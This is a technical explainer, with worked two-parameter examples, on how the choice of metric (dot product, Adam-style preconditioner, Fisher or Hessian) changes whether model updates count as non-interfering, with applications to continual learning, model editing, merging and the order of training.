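# How the choice of metric changes what counts as a non-interfering model update

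## How can the same two updates interfere under one metric and not under another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters to improve the network's outputs on a set of examples. Because every input runs through the same parameters, a change that improves the network's arithmetic may also alter its French. People who train, edit or audit networks want to know beforehand whether that will happen.

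A popular test treats each update as an arrow in the space of all possible parameter settings, and counts two updates as non-interfering if their arrows are at right angles, or orthogonal. But whether two arrows are at right angles depends on how angles are measured. A rule for measuring them is called a metric. Unlike physical space, the space of a network's weights has no obvious metric, so someone has to choose one. Two arrows at right angles under one metric can form an acute angle under a second and an obtuse angle under a third.

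### Losses, gradients and updates

The network's parameters form a list, θ. A loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does at some task, usually averaged over examples. For a language model it is typically the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The gradient g lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, so its i-th entry is ∂L/∂θ_i. An update δ is the change that training makes to the parameters, so θ becomes θ + δ. The simplest method, gradient descent, sets δ = −ηg, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but computes g on a fresh random sample of examples at each step.

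A small update changes any loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ g'δ = g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + …

where g is the gradient of that loss and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. The approximation leaves out everything that depends on the square or higher powers of δ, and "to first order" is shorthand for leaving those out. The sum on the right is the dot product of g and δ. Now let the update come from training on task A while the loss belongs to task B. Putting −ηg_A in place of δ gives

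ΔL_B ≈ −η g_B'g_A.

To first order, the dot product of the two tasks' gradients determines how A's update interferes with task B. B's loss falls along with A's if the product is positive, rises if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer between two examples as a positive value of this product and interference as a negative value, provided the network trains with SGD. That condition matters because the formula above comes from substituting SGD's update. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) uses the same product and adds a third case, an expected value of zero for tasks that have no knowledge to transfer.

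### What a metric adds

The dot product is one of a family of inner products. Each is defined by a symmetric, positive definite matrix M, called the metric. "Positive definite" means that a'Ma is positive for every nonzero vector a. Under M, the inner product of a and b is a'Mb, the length of a is the square root of a'Ma, and a and b are orthogonal when a'Mb = 0. When M is the identity matrix, these are the dot product, ordinary "Euclidean" length, and ordinary orthogonality.

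*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a mountaineer who plans the steepest way up by drawing a line perpendicular to the contour lines on a map. This works if the map is faithful. If the map is sheared, the perpendicular line corresponds to a different route on the ground, even though the mountain is the same. The mountaineer can check the map against the ground, but someone looking at a network's weights has no equivalent of the ground to check against.

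Gradient descent already contains a choice of this kind. People describe −g as the direction of steepest descent, meaning the greatest drop in loss for a step of fixed length, and the length in question is Euclidean. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the general rule: measure length with M instead, and the steepest direction becomes −M⁻¹g. Sunehag, Trumpf and colleagues (2009), in *Variable Metric Stochastic Approximation Theory*, write the same thing from the optimizer's side, as an ordinary gradient that a positive definite matrix multiplies before the step. That matrix is the preconditioner P:

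δ = −ηPg,

with P = M⁻¹ for steepest descent under M. The widely used optimizer Adam has a diagonal P, which it keeps recomputing from the sizes of recent gradients. For any such method the interference formula needs P in the middle:

ΔL_B ≈ −η g_B'Pg_A.

### One pair of gradients, three answers

Suppose a model has two parameters, and task A has gradient (1, 1) while task B has gradient (1, −1). The dot product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so by the usual test the tasks do not interfere. We now take one step on task A with each of three preconditioners, using a learning rate of 0.1. Here diag(1, 0.01) is the matrix that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and divides the second by 100.

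| Preconditioner P | Update δ | g_B'Pg_A | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (plain gradient descent) | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| diag(1, 0.01) | (−0.1, −0.001) | 0.99 | −0.101 | −0.099 |
| diag(0.01, 1) | (−0.001, −0.1) | −0.99 | −0.101 | +0.099 |

The two tasks' gradients have the same sign in the first parameter and opposite signs in the second. Plain gradient descent weights the parameters equally, so the effects of a step for A on B's loss cancel. In the second row, the first parameter has nearly all the weight, and a step meant only for A helps B almost as much. In the third row, the second parameter has nearly all the weight, and the step harms B by the same amount. A's loss falls by 0.101 in both of these rows, so it doesn't show whether B was helped or harmed. Because g_A'Pg_A is positive for every positive definite P, a small enough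 step on A lowers A's loss under any such preconditioner, but it can raise or lower B's loss depending on P.

A simple change of units is enough to produce the 100 to 1 ratio. Suppose we store the second parameter as φ = 10θ_2 and leave the network otherwise unchanged. The gradients with respect to the new parameters are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their plain dot product is 0.99. Ordinary gradient descent in the new units is exactly the case in the second row of the table. Surace and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of coordinates the "wicked-map problem", after the wicked hotelier who gives their mountaineer the sheared map. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) attributes the problem to ignoring the implicitly assumed metric. The discrepancy disappears when the metric is transformed along with the parameters.

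A change of metric can reverse the verdict even when the dot product of two gradients is not exactly zero. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) proves how uneven a diagonal metric must be to do this. When the positive terms in the dot product outweigh the negative ones, some diagonal metric can bring the total to zero or below if and only if the ratio of its largest entry to its smallest is at least the ratio of the positive sum to the absolute value of the negative sum. If the gradients' cosine (their dot product divided by both lengths) is 0.1, a ratio of about 1.2 can be enough, while a cosine of 0.9 requires a ratio of at least 19. According to the paper, Adam's scales routinely span several orders of magnitude in trained networks.

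A wide spread of scales makes a flip possible but does not guarantee one. The scaling must also damp the coordinates where the tasks agree more than those where they conflict. A cosine near zero can arise because positive and negative products cancel or because each product is zero, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In the second case, A's gradient is nonzero only on parameters where B's is zero, so no diagonal preconditioner can create interference.

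Nearly orthogonal gradients are common, so this matters in practice. *PiKE* (2025), which studies how to mix training data, reports that the gradients of different tasks in large language model training are typically aligned or nearly orthogonal and seldom conflict. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) measures the cosine between a task's gradient and the gradient from unrelated text, on the neurons that carry out the task. In a billion-parameter model, the cosine averages less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02, which the paper interprets as "little to no gradient interference". Under plain gradient descent, that interpretation follows from the formula, but under another optimizer the cosine would have to be recomputed with P included. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) excludes Adam-like optimizers from its analysis of conflicting gradients because their preconditioning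 distorts the space.

### A metric built from the outputs

Neither the dot product nor Adam's scaling refers directly to how much the network's outputs move. For a network that outputs probabilities there is a standard way to bring them in. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution q from a distribution p is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take the model's predictions before and after an update and average the divergence over some set of inputs. Because the average has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, its first-order term vanishes, and the leading term is quadratic. Martens gives the expansion:

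average KL ≈ ½δ'Fδ.

The matrix F is the Fisher information matrix. It is the average of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)', where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, x runs over the chosen inputs and y is an output drawn from the model's own predictions. Under this metric, an update is long if it changes the predictions a lot, even if it barely changes the weights. Some nonzero updates may have length zero because they leave the predictions on those inputs unchanged to first order, in which case F is only positive semidefinite. Changing the units of a parameter doesn't affect these lengths, since KL divergence depends only on the distributions being compared, not on how the model is parameterized.

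A Fisher matrix is computed on a particular set of inputs. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) uses both an old-data Fisher, from the tasks to be protected, and a new-data Fisher, from the task in training. The same update can be short under one and long under the other.

Here is the two-parameter example again, this time with the updates fixed and only the metric changing. Let a toy model predict two quantities, each as a normal distribution, and let its parameters be the two means. Moving a mean by d, in a distribution with standard deviation σ, produces a KL divergence of exactly d²/(2σ²). If the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the Fisher matrix is diag(1, 0.01). Take the updates a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). Each alone produces a divergence of 0.505. Together they shift the parameters by (2, 0) and produce a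 divergence of 2, nearly double the sum of the separate effects. Now exchange the standard deviations. Each update alone still gives 0.505, but the pair gives 0.02: the two changes almost cancel where the predictions are sensitive. With both standard deviations equal to 1, each update gives 1 and the pair gives 2, and only in this last case do the effects simply add. The general formula is

½(a + b)'F(a + b) = ½a'Fa + ½b'Fb + a'Fb,

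and the cross-term a'Fb takes the values 0.99, −0.99 and 0 in the three cases. Its sign has a different meaning from the sign in the earlier table. A positive cross-term means that the updates move the predictions in the same direction, which may be good or bad for any particular task.

Changing P changes the step and therefore its effect on the model, whereas changing M changes only how we describe steps already chosen. For a given update δ, the first-order change in B's loss is g_B'δ, which doesn't depend on the metric. When M is the inverse of P, the updates −ηPg_A and −ηPg_B have the inner product η²g_A'Pg_B under M, so if they are orthogonal, they also don't interfere to first order. When M is not the inverse of P, checking whether the updates are orthogonal under M can give the wrong answer about whether they interfere.

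### Where the question came from

Researchers worried about interference before these formulas existed. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 that contain a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. The phenomenon was named catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, because people forget old material much more gradually as they learn new material.

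Researchers used orthogonality as a remedy for interference almost from the start. Nearly all the early techniques that French reviews tried to reduce the overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new patterns, some by making the input codes orthogonal and others by making the activity of the hidden units orthogonal. Later work on gradients moved the idea from patterns of activity to parameter space, where orthogonality also depends on the optimizer and the units in which the parameters are measured.

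### Four practices that need an answer

Continual learning aims to train one network on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) describes one such method, averaged gradient episodic memory, which compares the new task's gradient with a gradient from stored old examples and removes the conflicting component if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. Model editing aims to change one thing a finished model has learned, such as the name of a company's chief executive, and leave its other answers alone. Influence functions are used to trace a model's output back to the training examples responsible for it, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests this use. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes them as estimates of how some function of the trained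 parameters responds when one training sentence gets more or less weight. The classical estimate multiplies two gradients with the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives between them, in the place of P. Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, among other things, and its developers want the refusals to survive when a customer later trains the model on medical notes or legal contracts.

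In each of these practices, someone computes an inner product of two vectors, with or without a matrix between them, and treats a value near zero as proof that an update is safe to make or that two things are unrelated. Algebra can show that this conclusion is correct for one very small step under a stated optimizer, but real training takes thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. We have to run the updated model to find out whether it still gets the old sums right or still refuses the requests it used to refuse. It remains an open question which of these conclusions, under which metric, match the updated model's behavior.

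## Which kinds of non-interference depend on the metric?

Calling an update non-interfering can mean at least four things: that it leaves another task's loss unchanged, that it leaves the model's outputs unchanged on some set of inputs, that it is orthogonal to some other update, or that two training steps give the same result in either order. Each condition is precise, and each requires different information to check.

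| Condition | Formula | What you need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No first-order interference | g_B'δ = 0 | the update and B's gradient |
| Output invariance | Jδ = 0 | the update and the protected inputs |
| Orthogonal updates | a'Mb = 0 | both updates and a metric M |
| Order independence | P(H_B P g_A − H_A P g_B) = 0 | both gradients, the preconditioner P and both losses' second derivatives |

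J is the Jacobian of the outputs, which lists how fast each output on each protected input changes with each parameter. H_A and H_B are the Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) of the two losses. The formulas for first-order interference and output invariance contain neither M nor P, so whether a given update counts as non-interfering in either sense doesn't depend on the metric.

### Gradients and updates are different kinds of object

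An update is a change to the parameters, and a gradient is a linear function that takes an update and returns the first-order change in the loss. They look interchangeable because software stores both as lists of the same length.

A price list and a shopping list are related in the same way. The bill is the sum of each quantity times its price. If the shop starts selling flour by the gram instead of the kilogram, the quantity becomes 1,000 times larger, the price becomes 1,000 times smaller and the bill stays the same. But it would make no sense to add the price list to the shopping list, or to ask whether two shops' price lists are at right angles, since the answer to that question would change with the units.

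Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) argue in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* that ordinary gradient descent fails a "type check" because it subtracts the learning rate times the gradient directly from the weights. They say the gradient must first pass through a map that turns it into an update. The preconditioner P is such a map, and for ordinary gradient descent it is the identity matrix.

Using the identity gives a different step when we change the units. If we store the second parameter as φ = 10θ_2, as in the earlier example, the second entry of every update becomes ten times larger and the second entry of every gradient ten times smaller. A plain gradient step in the new units is therefore −η(g_1, g_2/10). Converting this step back to the old units divides its second entry by ten again, which gives −η(g_1, g_2/100), the same step that P = diag(1, 0.01) produces in the old units.

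More generally, if the new parameters are Cθ for some invertible matrix C, updates become Cδ and gradients become (C')⁻¹g, so their product g'δ doesn't change. Plain gradient descent in the new parameters is equivalent to gradient descent in the old ones with the preconditioner (C'C)⁻¹. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* derives the same rules for smooth nonlinear changes of parameters, where C varies from point to point.

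Confusing gradients with updates can make a method depend on the parameters' units even when its designers meant to avoid that. Garg and colleagues use Fisher matrices for old and new data, and look for a vector u that brings F_new⁻¹u as close as possible to the new task's gradient g. But F_new⁻¹u is an update, so it scales differently from g. If the second parameter is rescaled tenfold, the second entry of F_new⁻¹u grows by a factor of ten while that of g shrinks by a factor of ten, and a different u gives the best match. The paper describes the resulting direction as invariant under reparameterization. Its proof that the Fisher length of an update is invariant doesn't cover this case, because the difference between a gradient and an update is not an update. Matching F_new⁻¹u to the natural gradient F_new⁻¹g would avoid the problem.

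### When another task's loss stays the same

If we already have the update, for example from subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it, we can compute g_B'δ directly in any units. In the second row of the earlier table, the update (−0.1, −0.001) and the gradient (1, −1) gave −0.099. In the tenfold units these become (−0.1, −0.01) and (1, −0.1), and the result is still −0.099.

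The preconditioner matters only when we predict the update from A's gradient instead of measuring it. The cosine between two gradients is one such prediction, and it assumes plain gradient descent.

An update with g_B'δ = 0 can still interfere with B. Since g_B is an average over B's examples, an update may improve some answers and worsen others while the average stays the same. More seriously, g_B is zero wherever B's loss is at a minimum, so every update passes the test there, including one that would destroy performance on B. Continual learning often starts near such a minimum. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) describes the standard setting, in which the model is first optimized on the old data and then trained with the new loss. The damage to the old task is then mostly second-order, and a test based on that task's gradient will miss it.

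### When the outputs stay the same

Output invariance is stricter than loss invariance. If Jδ = 0, no output on the protected inputs changes to first order, so no loss computed from those outputs does either. But a loss can stay the same while the outputs change. For example, if raising either of two outputs increases a loss equally, an update that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged to first order.

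For a language model or a classifier we can state the condition in terms of the Fisher matrix. Such a model computes a score z_i for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ_j exp(z_j). On one input, let u_i be the first-order change that an update makes to score i, and let ū = Σ_i p_i u_i be the average change. The probability p_i then changes by p_i(u_i − ū). Martens writes the Fisher matrix as an average over inputs of the Jacobian of the scores, multiplied on both sides of a small matrix that depends on the output distribution. For softmax outputs this gives

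δ'Fδ = average over inputs of Σ_i p_i(u_i − ū)².

Every term is a square with a positive weight, so the total is zero only if each u_i equals ū on every input, and then no probability changes. The null space of the old-data Fisher is therefore exactly the set of updates that leave the predicted probabilities on the old inputs unchanged to first order. This set includes updates that add the same amount to all the scores, since such a shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The "outputs" in Jδ = 0 should therefore be the probabilities, not the scores.

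The rank of the Fisher matrix is the number of independent directions it restricts, and it is at most the number of protected inputs times one less than the number of classes. With 1,000 protected images in ten classes, the rank is at most 9,000. A network with a million parameters can therefore still learn in at least 991,000 dimensions without changing any of the protected predictions to first order. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each predicted token can restrict up to 49,999 directions. If the model has a billion parameters, the bound no longer guarantees that any such dimensions remain after about 20,000 tokens of protected text.

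A Fisher matrix with a null space has no inverse. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* points out that practitioners usually deal with this by damping, or adding a small multiple of the identity to get F + λI. Damping makes the matrix invertible by removing the null space, so an update that changes no prediction now has a positive length, and that length depends on the units of the parameters.

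The "empirical Fisher", a common shortcut, can do worse. It uses the gradients for the labels in the data instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. Martens gives an example with one parameter θ, a normal prediction with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and a single data point at zero. The true Fisher is 1 everywhere, while the empirical Fisher is θ², which is zero at the optimum, where the model fits the data best. Every update from that point would therefore count as safe under the empirical Fisher.

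### A case where the algebra is exact

So far everything has held only to first order. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, works out a case that needs no approximation. Let a frozen part of the network turn each input x into a list of features φ(x), and let training change only the weights w of a linear layer on top, so that the prediction is w'φ(x). With squared loss, and with w_A as weights that fit task A as well as possible, the excess loss on A is

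L_A(w) = ½(w − w_A)'Σ_A(w − w_A),

where Σ_A is the average of φ(x)φ(x)' over A's inputs. This is the covariance matrix of the features, except that nobody subtracts their means. Now train on B and let Δ be the total change in the weights. Substituting w_A + Δ gives a forgetting of exactly ½Δ'Σ_AΔ, for an update of any size and any origin. It is zero if and only if Σ_AΔ = 0, which is output invariance again.

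For example, suppose all of A's inputs have the features (1, 1). An update of (1, −1) leaves every prediction unchanged, so A's loss stays the same. An update of (1, 1) has the same Euclidean length, but it changes every prediction by 2 and raises A's loss by 2.

In this setting, Σ_A is both the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix of A's loss. It is also the Fisher matrix if we treat the model's prediction as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Several candidate metrics therefore coincide, so choosing among them does not change which updates count as non-interfering. Störk checked the formula on 160 random pairs of tasks and found agreement to machine precision. For a network with one hidden layer, forgetting predicted from the last layer's features still had a correlation above 0.9999 with measured forgetting. But when the features are also trained, the predictions get worse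 with depth, and the correlation falls to about 0.4 at some depths.

For the general case Störk gives

ΔL_A = g_A'Δ + ½Δ'H̄_AΔ,

where H̄_A averages the Hessian along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, with more weight on the earlier part. This is exact too, but we can only compute H̄_A once we know where training ended up. There is also a version that dispenses with parameters. If the model has learned A's true probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, forgetting equals the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions on A's data. The old-data Fisher approximates exactly this quantity for small updates, which is a good reason to prefer it to the dot product when the old task is fully trained.

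If two tasks use the same features in conflicting ways, restricting updates to one task's null space protects that task but limits learning on the other. In one of Störk's experiments, ordinary training on B raised A's loss by 13.94. Restricting the updates to A's null space kept A's loss at essentially zero but left B with a loss of 13.94.

### A null space survives a change of units, but top eigenvectors do not

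Many methods protect the "most important" directions of the old task, defined as the eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix F with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction v for which Fv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. For example, *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) compares tasks by how far the leading eigenvectors of their Fisher matrices overlap. These eigenvectors depend on the units of the parameters as well as on the model.

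If the Fisher matrix is F = diag(1, 4), its top eigenvector lies along the second parameter, θ_2. Rescaling that parameter to φ = 10θ_2 divides the second entry by 10² = 100, because the Fisher matrix measures an update by a quadratic form. The matrix becomes diag(1, 0.04), and its top eigenvector now lies along the first parameter. A method that protects only the top eigenvector's direction would therefore freeze the second parameter before the change of units and the first parameter after it, even though the model and its outputs are the same.

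Eigenvectors of F with nonzero eigenvalues generally depend on the units because the equation Fv = λv sets a gradient equal to a multiple of an update. Multiplying an update by F gives an object that transforms like a gradient, and gradients and updates transform differently when the units change. The equation for the null space, Fv = 0, remains true in any units. For example, the null direction of F = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], written row by row, is (1, −1). After the tenfold change of units, the matrix is [[1, 0.1], [0.1, 0.01]] and its null direction is (1, −10), which is the same change to the model in the new units.

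Parameter scaling matters even if nobody rescales parameters halfway through a project, because some networks can compute the same function with differently scaled weights. If a unit uses the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can multiply its incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the network computes. Training could have ended at either version, and the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix can differ between them.

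The eigenvectors become meaningful again once we choose a second matrix to compare with. For example, we could look for directions that satisfy F_old v = λF_new v, where both sides transform like gradients. The direction with the largest λ is the update that changes predictions on old inputs most for a given change on new inputs. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* makes the general point for Hessians that the eigenvalues stay the same if we multiply the Hessian by the inverse of a metric and transform the metric along with everything else. Without a second matrix, "top eigenvectors of the Fisher" means the eigenvectors relative to the identity, in whatever units the software uses.

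In practice, null spaces depend on the metric too. With noisy estimates and many inputs, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so people set a threshold and treat directions with eigenvalues below it as null. Störk's method keeps a limited number of protected directions and drops the least active one when it runs out of space, but which one is least active depends on the units. Even an exact null space only determines which updates are permitted. Choosing the permitted update closest to the one we wanted still requires a metric to define distance.

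### When two updates are orthogonal

Orthogonality relates two updates, a and b, and is defined only once we choose a metric M. If M is the Fisher matrix F, the condition a'Fb = 0 means that the KL divergences of the two updates add to second order, as the expansion of ½(a + b)'F(a + b) showed earlier. Neither divergence has to be small. Output invariance is a much stronger condition, because if Fb = 0, then b is Fisher-orthogonal to every update.

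With the Hessian H of some loss as M, the changes in that loss add instead. To second order,

L(θ + a) − L(θ) ≈ g'a + ½a'Ha,

and the same holds for b. Write out the expansion for a + b and subtract the two separate ones. The gradient terms cancel, and what remains is a'Hb. Consider the loss θ_1θ_2 at the point (0, 0), with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The updates touch different parameters, so their dot product is zero, and either one alone leaves the loss at zero. Together they raise it to 1. The Hessian here is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], and a'Hb = 1.

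This Hessian is not strictly a metric, since it gives some updates a negative squared length. Martens shows that when we change parameters nonlinearly, say by storing a parameter's logarithm, the Hessian gains an extra term that contains the gradient, while the Fisher matrix does not. So whether two loss changes add can depend on the parameterization, except where the gradient is zero. This is because adding two updates in logarithms means multiplying in the original parameters, which gives a different combined update.

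The choice of matrix affects model merging, where people train copies of one model on separate tasks and combine the resulting weights. Störk trained linear layers on five rotations of a set of digit images. A merge weighted by each task's Σ reached an accuracy of 0.885, compared with 0.903 for separate solutions. Its residual loss was 0.032, compared with 0.38 for a merge that treated the weight space as Euclidean.

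Störk describes ordinary orthogonality as the special case of the merging condition in which Σ is proportional to the identity. The equation a'Σb = 0 does reduce to orthogonality in that case, but satisfying it doesn't make the merge harmless. If Σ_A is the identity, its null space contains only the zero vector, so adding any nonzero update for B to A's solution raises A's loss, whether or not that update is orthogonal to A's.

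One version of Fisher-orthogonality turns out to involve no Fisher matrix at all. The natural gradient of a task with gradient g is F⁻¹g. Suppose we require an update δ to be Fisher-orthogonal to it. Since F is symmetric,

(F⁻¹g)'Fδ = g'F⁻¹Fδ = g'δ.

A method that stores natural gradients from old tasks and keeps new updates Fisher-orthogonal to them imposes the same constraint as one that stores plain gradients g and requires g'δ = 0 for each new update δ, because the Fisher matrix and its inverse cancel. Under both methods, the old tasks' losses don't change to first order. The same cancellation happens with any invertible metric, provided it defines both the stored gradients and orthogonality. The methods may still differ in which of the permitted updates they choose.

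The cancellation only works if the natural gradient and the inner product use the same matrix. It fails if the natural gradient uses F_new and the inner product uses F_old, or if only one of the two matrices is damped. It also fails if the stored vector is the plain gradient g, so that the test checks whether g'Fδ is zero. For example, let F = diag(1, 0.01) and g = (1, −1). The update (1, 1) leaves the loss unchanged to first order, but the test rejects it because g'Fδ is 0.99. The update (−0.01, −1) raises the loss by 0.99 per unit of step length, but the test accepts it because g'Fδ is exactly zero. Replacing g with the natural gradient, (1, −100), makes the test correct for both updates.

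### A Fisher matrix belongs to a set of inputs

Whether two updates are orthogonal can depend on whether the Fisher is computed on old or new data. In the earlier linear layer, all old inputs have features (1, 1), while half the new inputs have (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). For normal predictions with variance 1, the old-data Fisher is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and the new-data Fisher is diag(0.5, 0.5). The updates a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) are therefore orthogonal under the new-data Fisher but not under the old-data Fisher.

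| | KL cost of a | KL cost of b | KL cost of both | Cross-term a'Fb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Old inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The updates are Fisher-orthogonal on the new data but reinforce each other on the old data. Someone who checked only the new-data Fisher would expect the KL divergences to add and would underestimate the change in the old predictions by half. The difference between the two metrics can also let the model learn from new data without changing its old predictions. For example, the update (1, −1) has no effect on the old inputs but produces a KL divergence of 0.5 on the new ones.

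The old-data Fisher is the relevant matrix for protecting old behavior. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a continual learning method, penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's entry on the matrix's diagonal. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise computes its Fisher on a reference distribution that represents the abilities the model should keep. It uses the matrix to identify which new training texts would move the weights in sensitive directions.

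Natural gradient descent normally uses the Fisher matrix of the current training data, which limits how far predictions on those data move but not how far predictions on other data move. Suppose the Fisher matrices for the new and old data are F_new = diag(1, 0.01) and F_old = diag(0.01, 1), and the new task's gradient is (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, the natural gradient step is (−0.01, −1). The resulting KL divergence is about 0.005 on the new inputs and 0.5 on the old ones. The step is larger along the second parameter because the new predictions hardly depend on it, but the old predictions depend on it almost entirely.

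### When the order of training doesn't matter

Order independence is about two steps in sequence. Take a step on A with a fixed preconditioner P, then a step on B. By the time we compute B's gradient the parameters have moved by −ηPg_A, so the gradient is approximately g_B − ηH_B P g_A. The two steps together change the parameters by

−ηP(g_A + g_B) + η²P H_B P g_A.

For B first and A second, the last term is η²P H_A P g_B. The difference between the two end points is therefore

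θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²P(H_B P g_A − H_A P g_B),

with an error of order η³. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this for plain gradient descent, where P is the identity, and notes that it carries over to fixed projections. The expression in brackets is then a Lie bracket, the standard measure of how far two flows fail to commute.

Orthogonal gradients don't guarantee that the order of training is irrelevant. Let task A's loss be θ_1 and task B's loss be θ_2 + θ_1θ_2. At (0, 0), their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Starting there with a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step on A followed by one on B ends at (−0.1, −0.09), while the reverse order ends at (−0.1, −0.1).

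The preconditioner can also change whether the order of the updates matters. Suppose A's loss is linear with gradient g_A = (1, 1), so that H_A = 0, and H_B is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. Under plain gradient descent, H_B g_A is zero, so the order makes no difference at this level of approximation. With P = diag(1, 0.01), H_B P g_A is (0.99, −0.99), so the order does make a difference.

Training steps can commute and still interfere with each other. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) observes that if the gradient flows of several training domains commuted, only the amount of training on each would matter, not the schedule. It then infers that the flows don't commute, since models forget. But forgetting can occur even when flows commute. Two linear losses θ and −θ have opposite gradients, so training on one completely undoes training on the other, yet their Hessians are zero, so their steps commute exactly.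 Showing that order matters requires running both orders and comparing the results.

Sweeney did this with language models, training only two weight matrices in the last layer. The method multiplies the predicted difference by the gradient of a target task, and the sign of the result predicts which training order gives the lower loss on that task. For instruction tuning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the prediction was right in 98.1% of 480 cases after one step per task, and in 73.1% after 20 steps. On ordinary text from different domains, with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, it was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 77.9% for a prediction from gradient cosines. The second derivatives therefore add information about the effect of order beyond the angle between gradients.

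All of these results are for plain gradient steps. After 20 steps per task, over 1,020 trials, forecast accuracy was 81.5% with SGD and 57.1% with AdamW, a variant of Adam (chance is 50%). The forecast used the identity for P, but replacing it with Adam's scaling at one moment would not fully correct the forecast. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so a step on A changes both the starting point of the next step on B and the rule for computing it. Sweeney suggests treating the parameters and both running averages as one state, and a first attempt along these lines reached 59.6% accuracy after 10 steps per task.

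## What geometry does each optimizer use?

A small update δ changes the loss by about g'δ, where g is the gradient. Doubling δ doubles this predicted change, so no step is best until we limit its size. Steepest descent takes the step that minimizes g'δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the step's size. The choice of norm affects the step's direction as well as its length, and it accounts for much of the difference between optimizers.

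### Four limits on step size

Martens's rule that the steepest direction under a metric M is −M⁻¹g follows from the limit δ'Mδ ≤ r². At the best step, g must be a negative multiple of Mδ, since otherwise we could slide along the boundary and lower the loss further. Solving for δ gives

δ = −r M⁻¹g / √(g'M⁻¹g).

Setting M to the identity matrix gives plain gradient descent. When M is the Fisher information matrix F, the limit applies to the KL divergence on the training inputs, and the step follows the natural gradient.

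If we limit the largest entry of δ in absolute value to r, each coordinate can change by up to r regardless of the others. The best step is therefore −r sign(g), where sign replaces each entry of g with 1, −1 or 0. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, point out that Adam reduces to this method, called sign descent, when we switch off its running averages.

The fourth norm, the spectral norm, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and measures the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any input vector. Write the layer's gradient as its singular value decomposition G = UΣV', where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. The steepest step of spectral norm r is −rUV', which keeps the directions in U and V but gives them all equal strength. The optimizer Muon approximates this step, using a running average of gradients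 in place of G. An older optimizer, Shampoo, multiplies the gradient on both sides to get L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4), where L accumulates GG' and R accumulates G'G. Bernstein and Newhouse show that without the accumulation, this product also equals UV'. They justify the spectral norm by proving an upper bound on a linear layer's squared loss that depends on the size of the update only through that norm.

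| What we limit | Steepest step | Optimizer | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | −r g/‖g‖ | gradient descent | a'b |
| Fisher length √(δ'Fδ) | −r F⁻¹g/√(g'F⁻¹g) | natural gradient | a'Fb |
| largest coordinate | −r sign(g) | sign descent; Adam without averaging | none |
| spectral norm of each layer's update | −r UV' | Muon; Shampoo without accumulation | none |

People often call Muon's steps "orthogonalized" because the rows or columns of UV' are perpendicular to each other. This property doesn't determine whether the step is orthogonal to another task's update.

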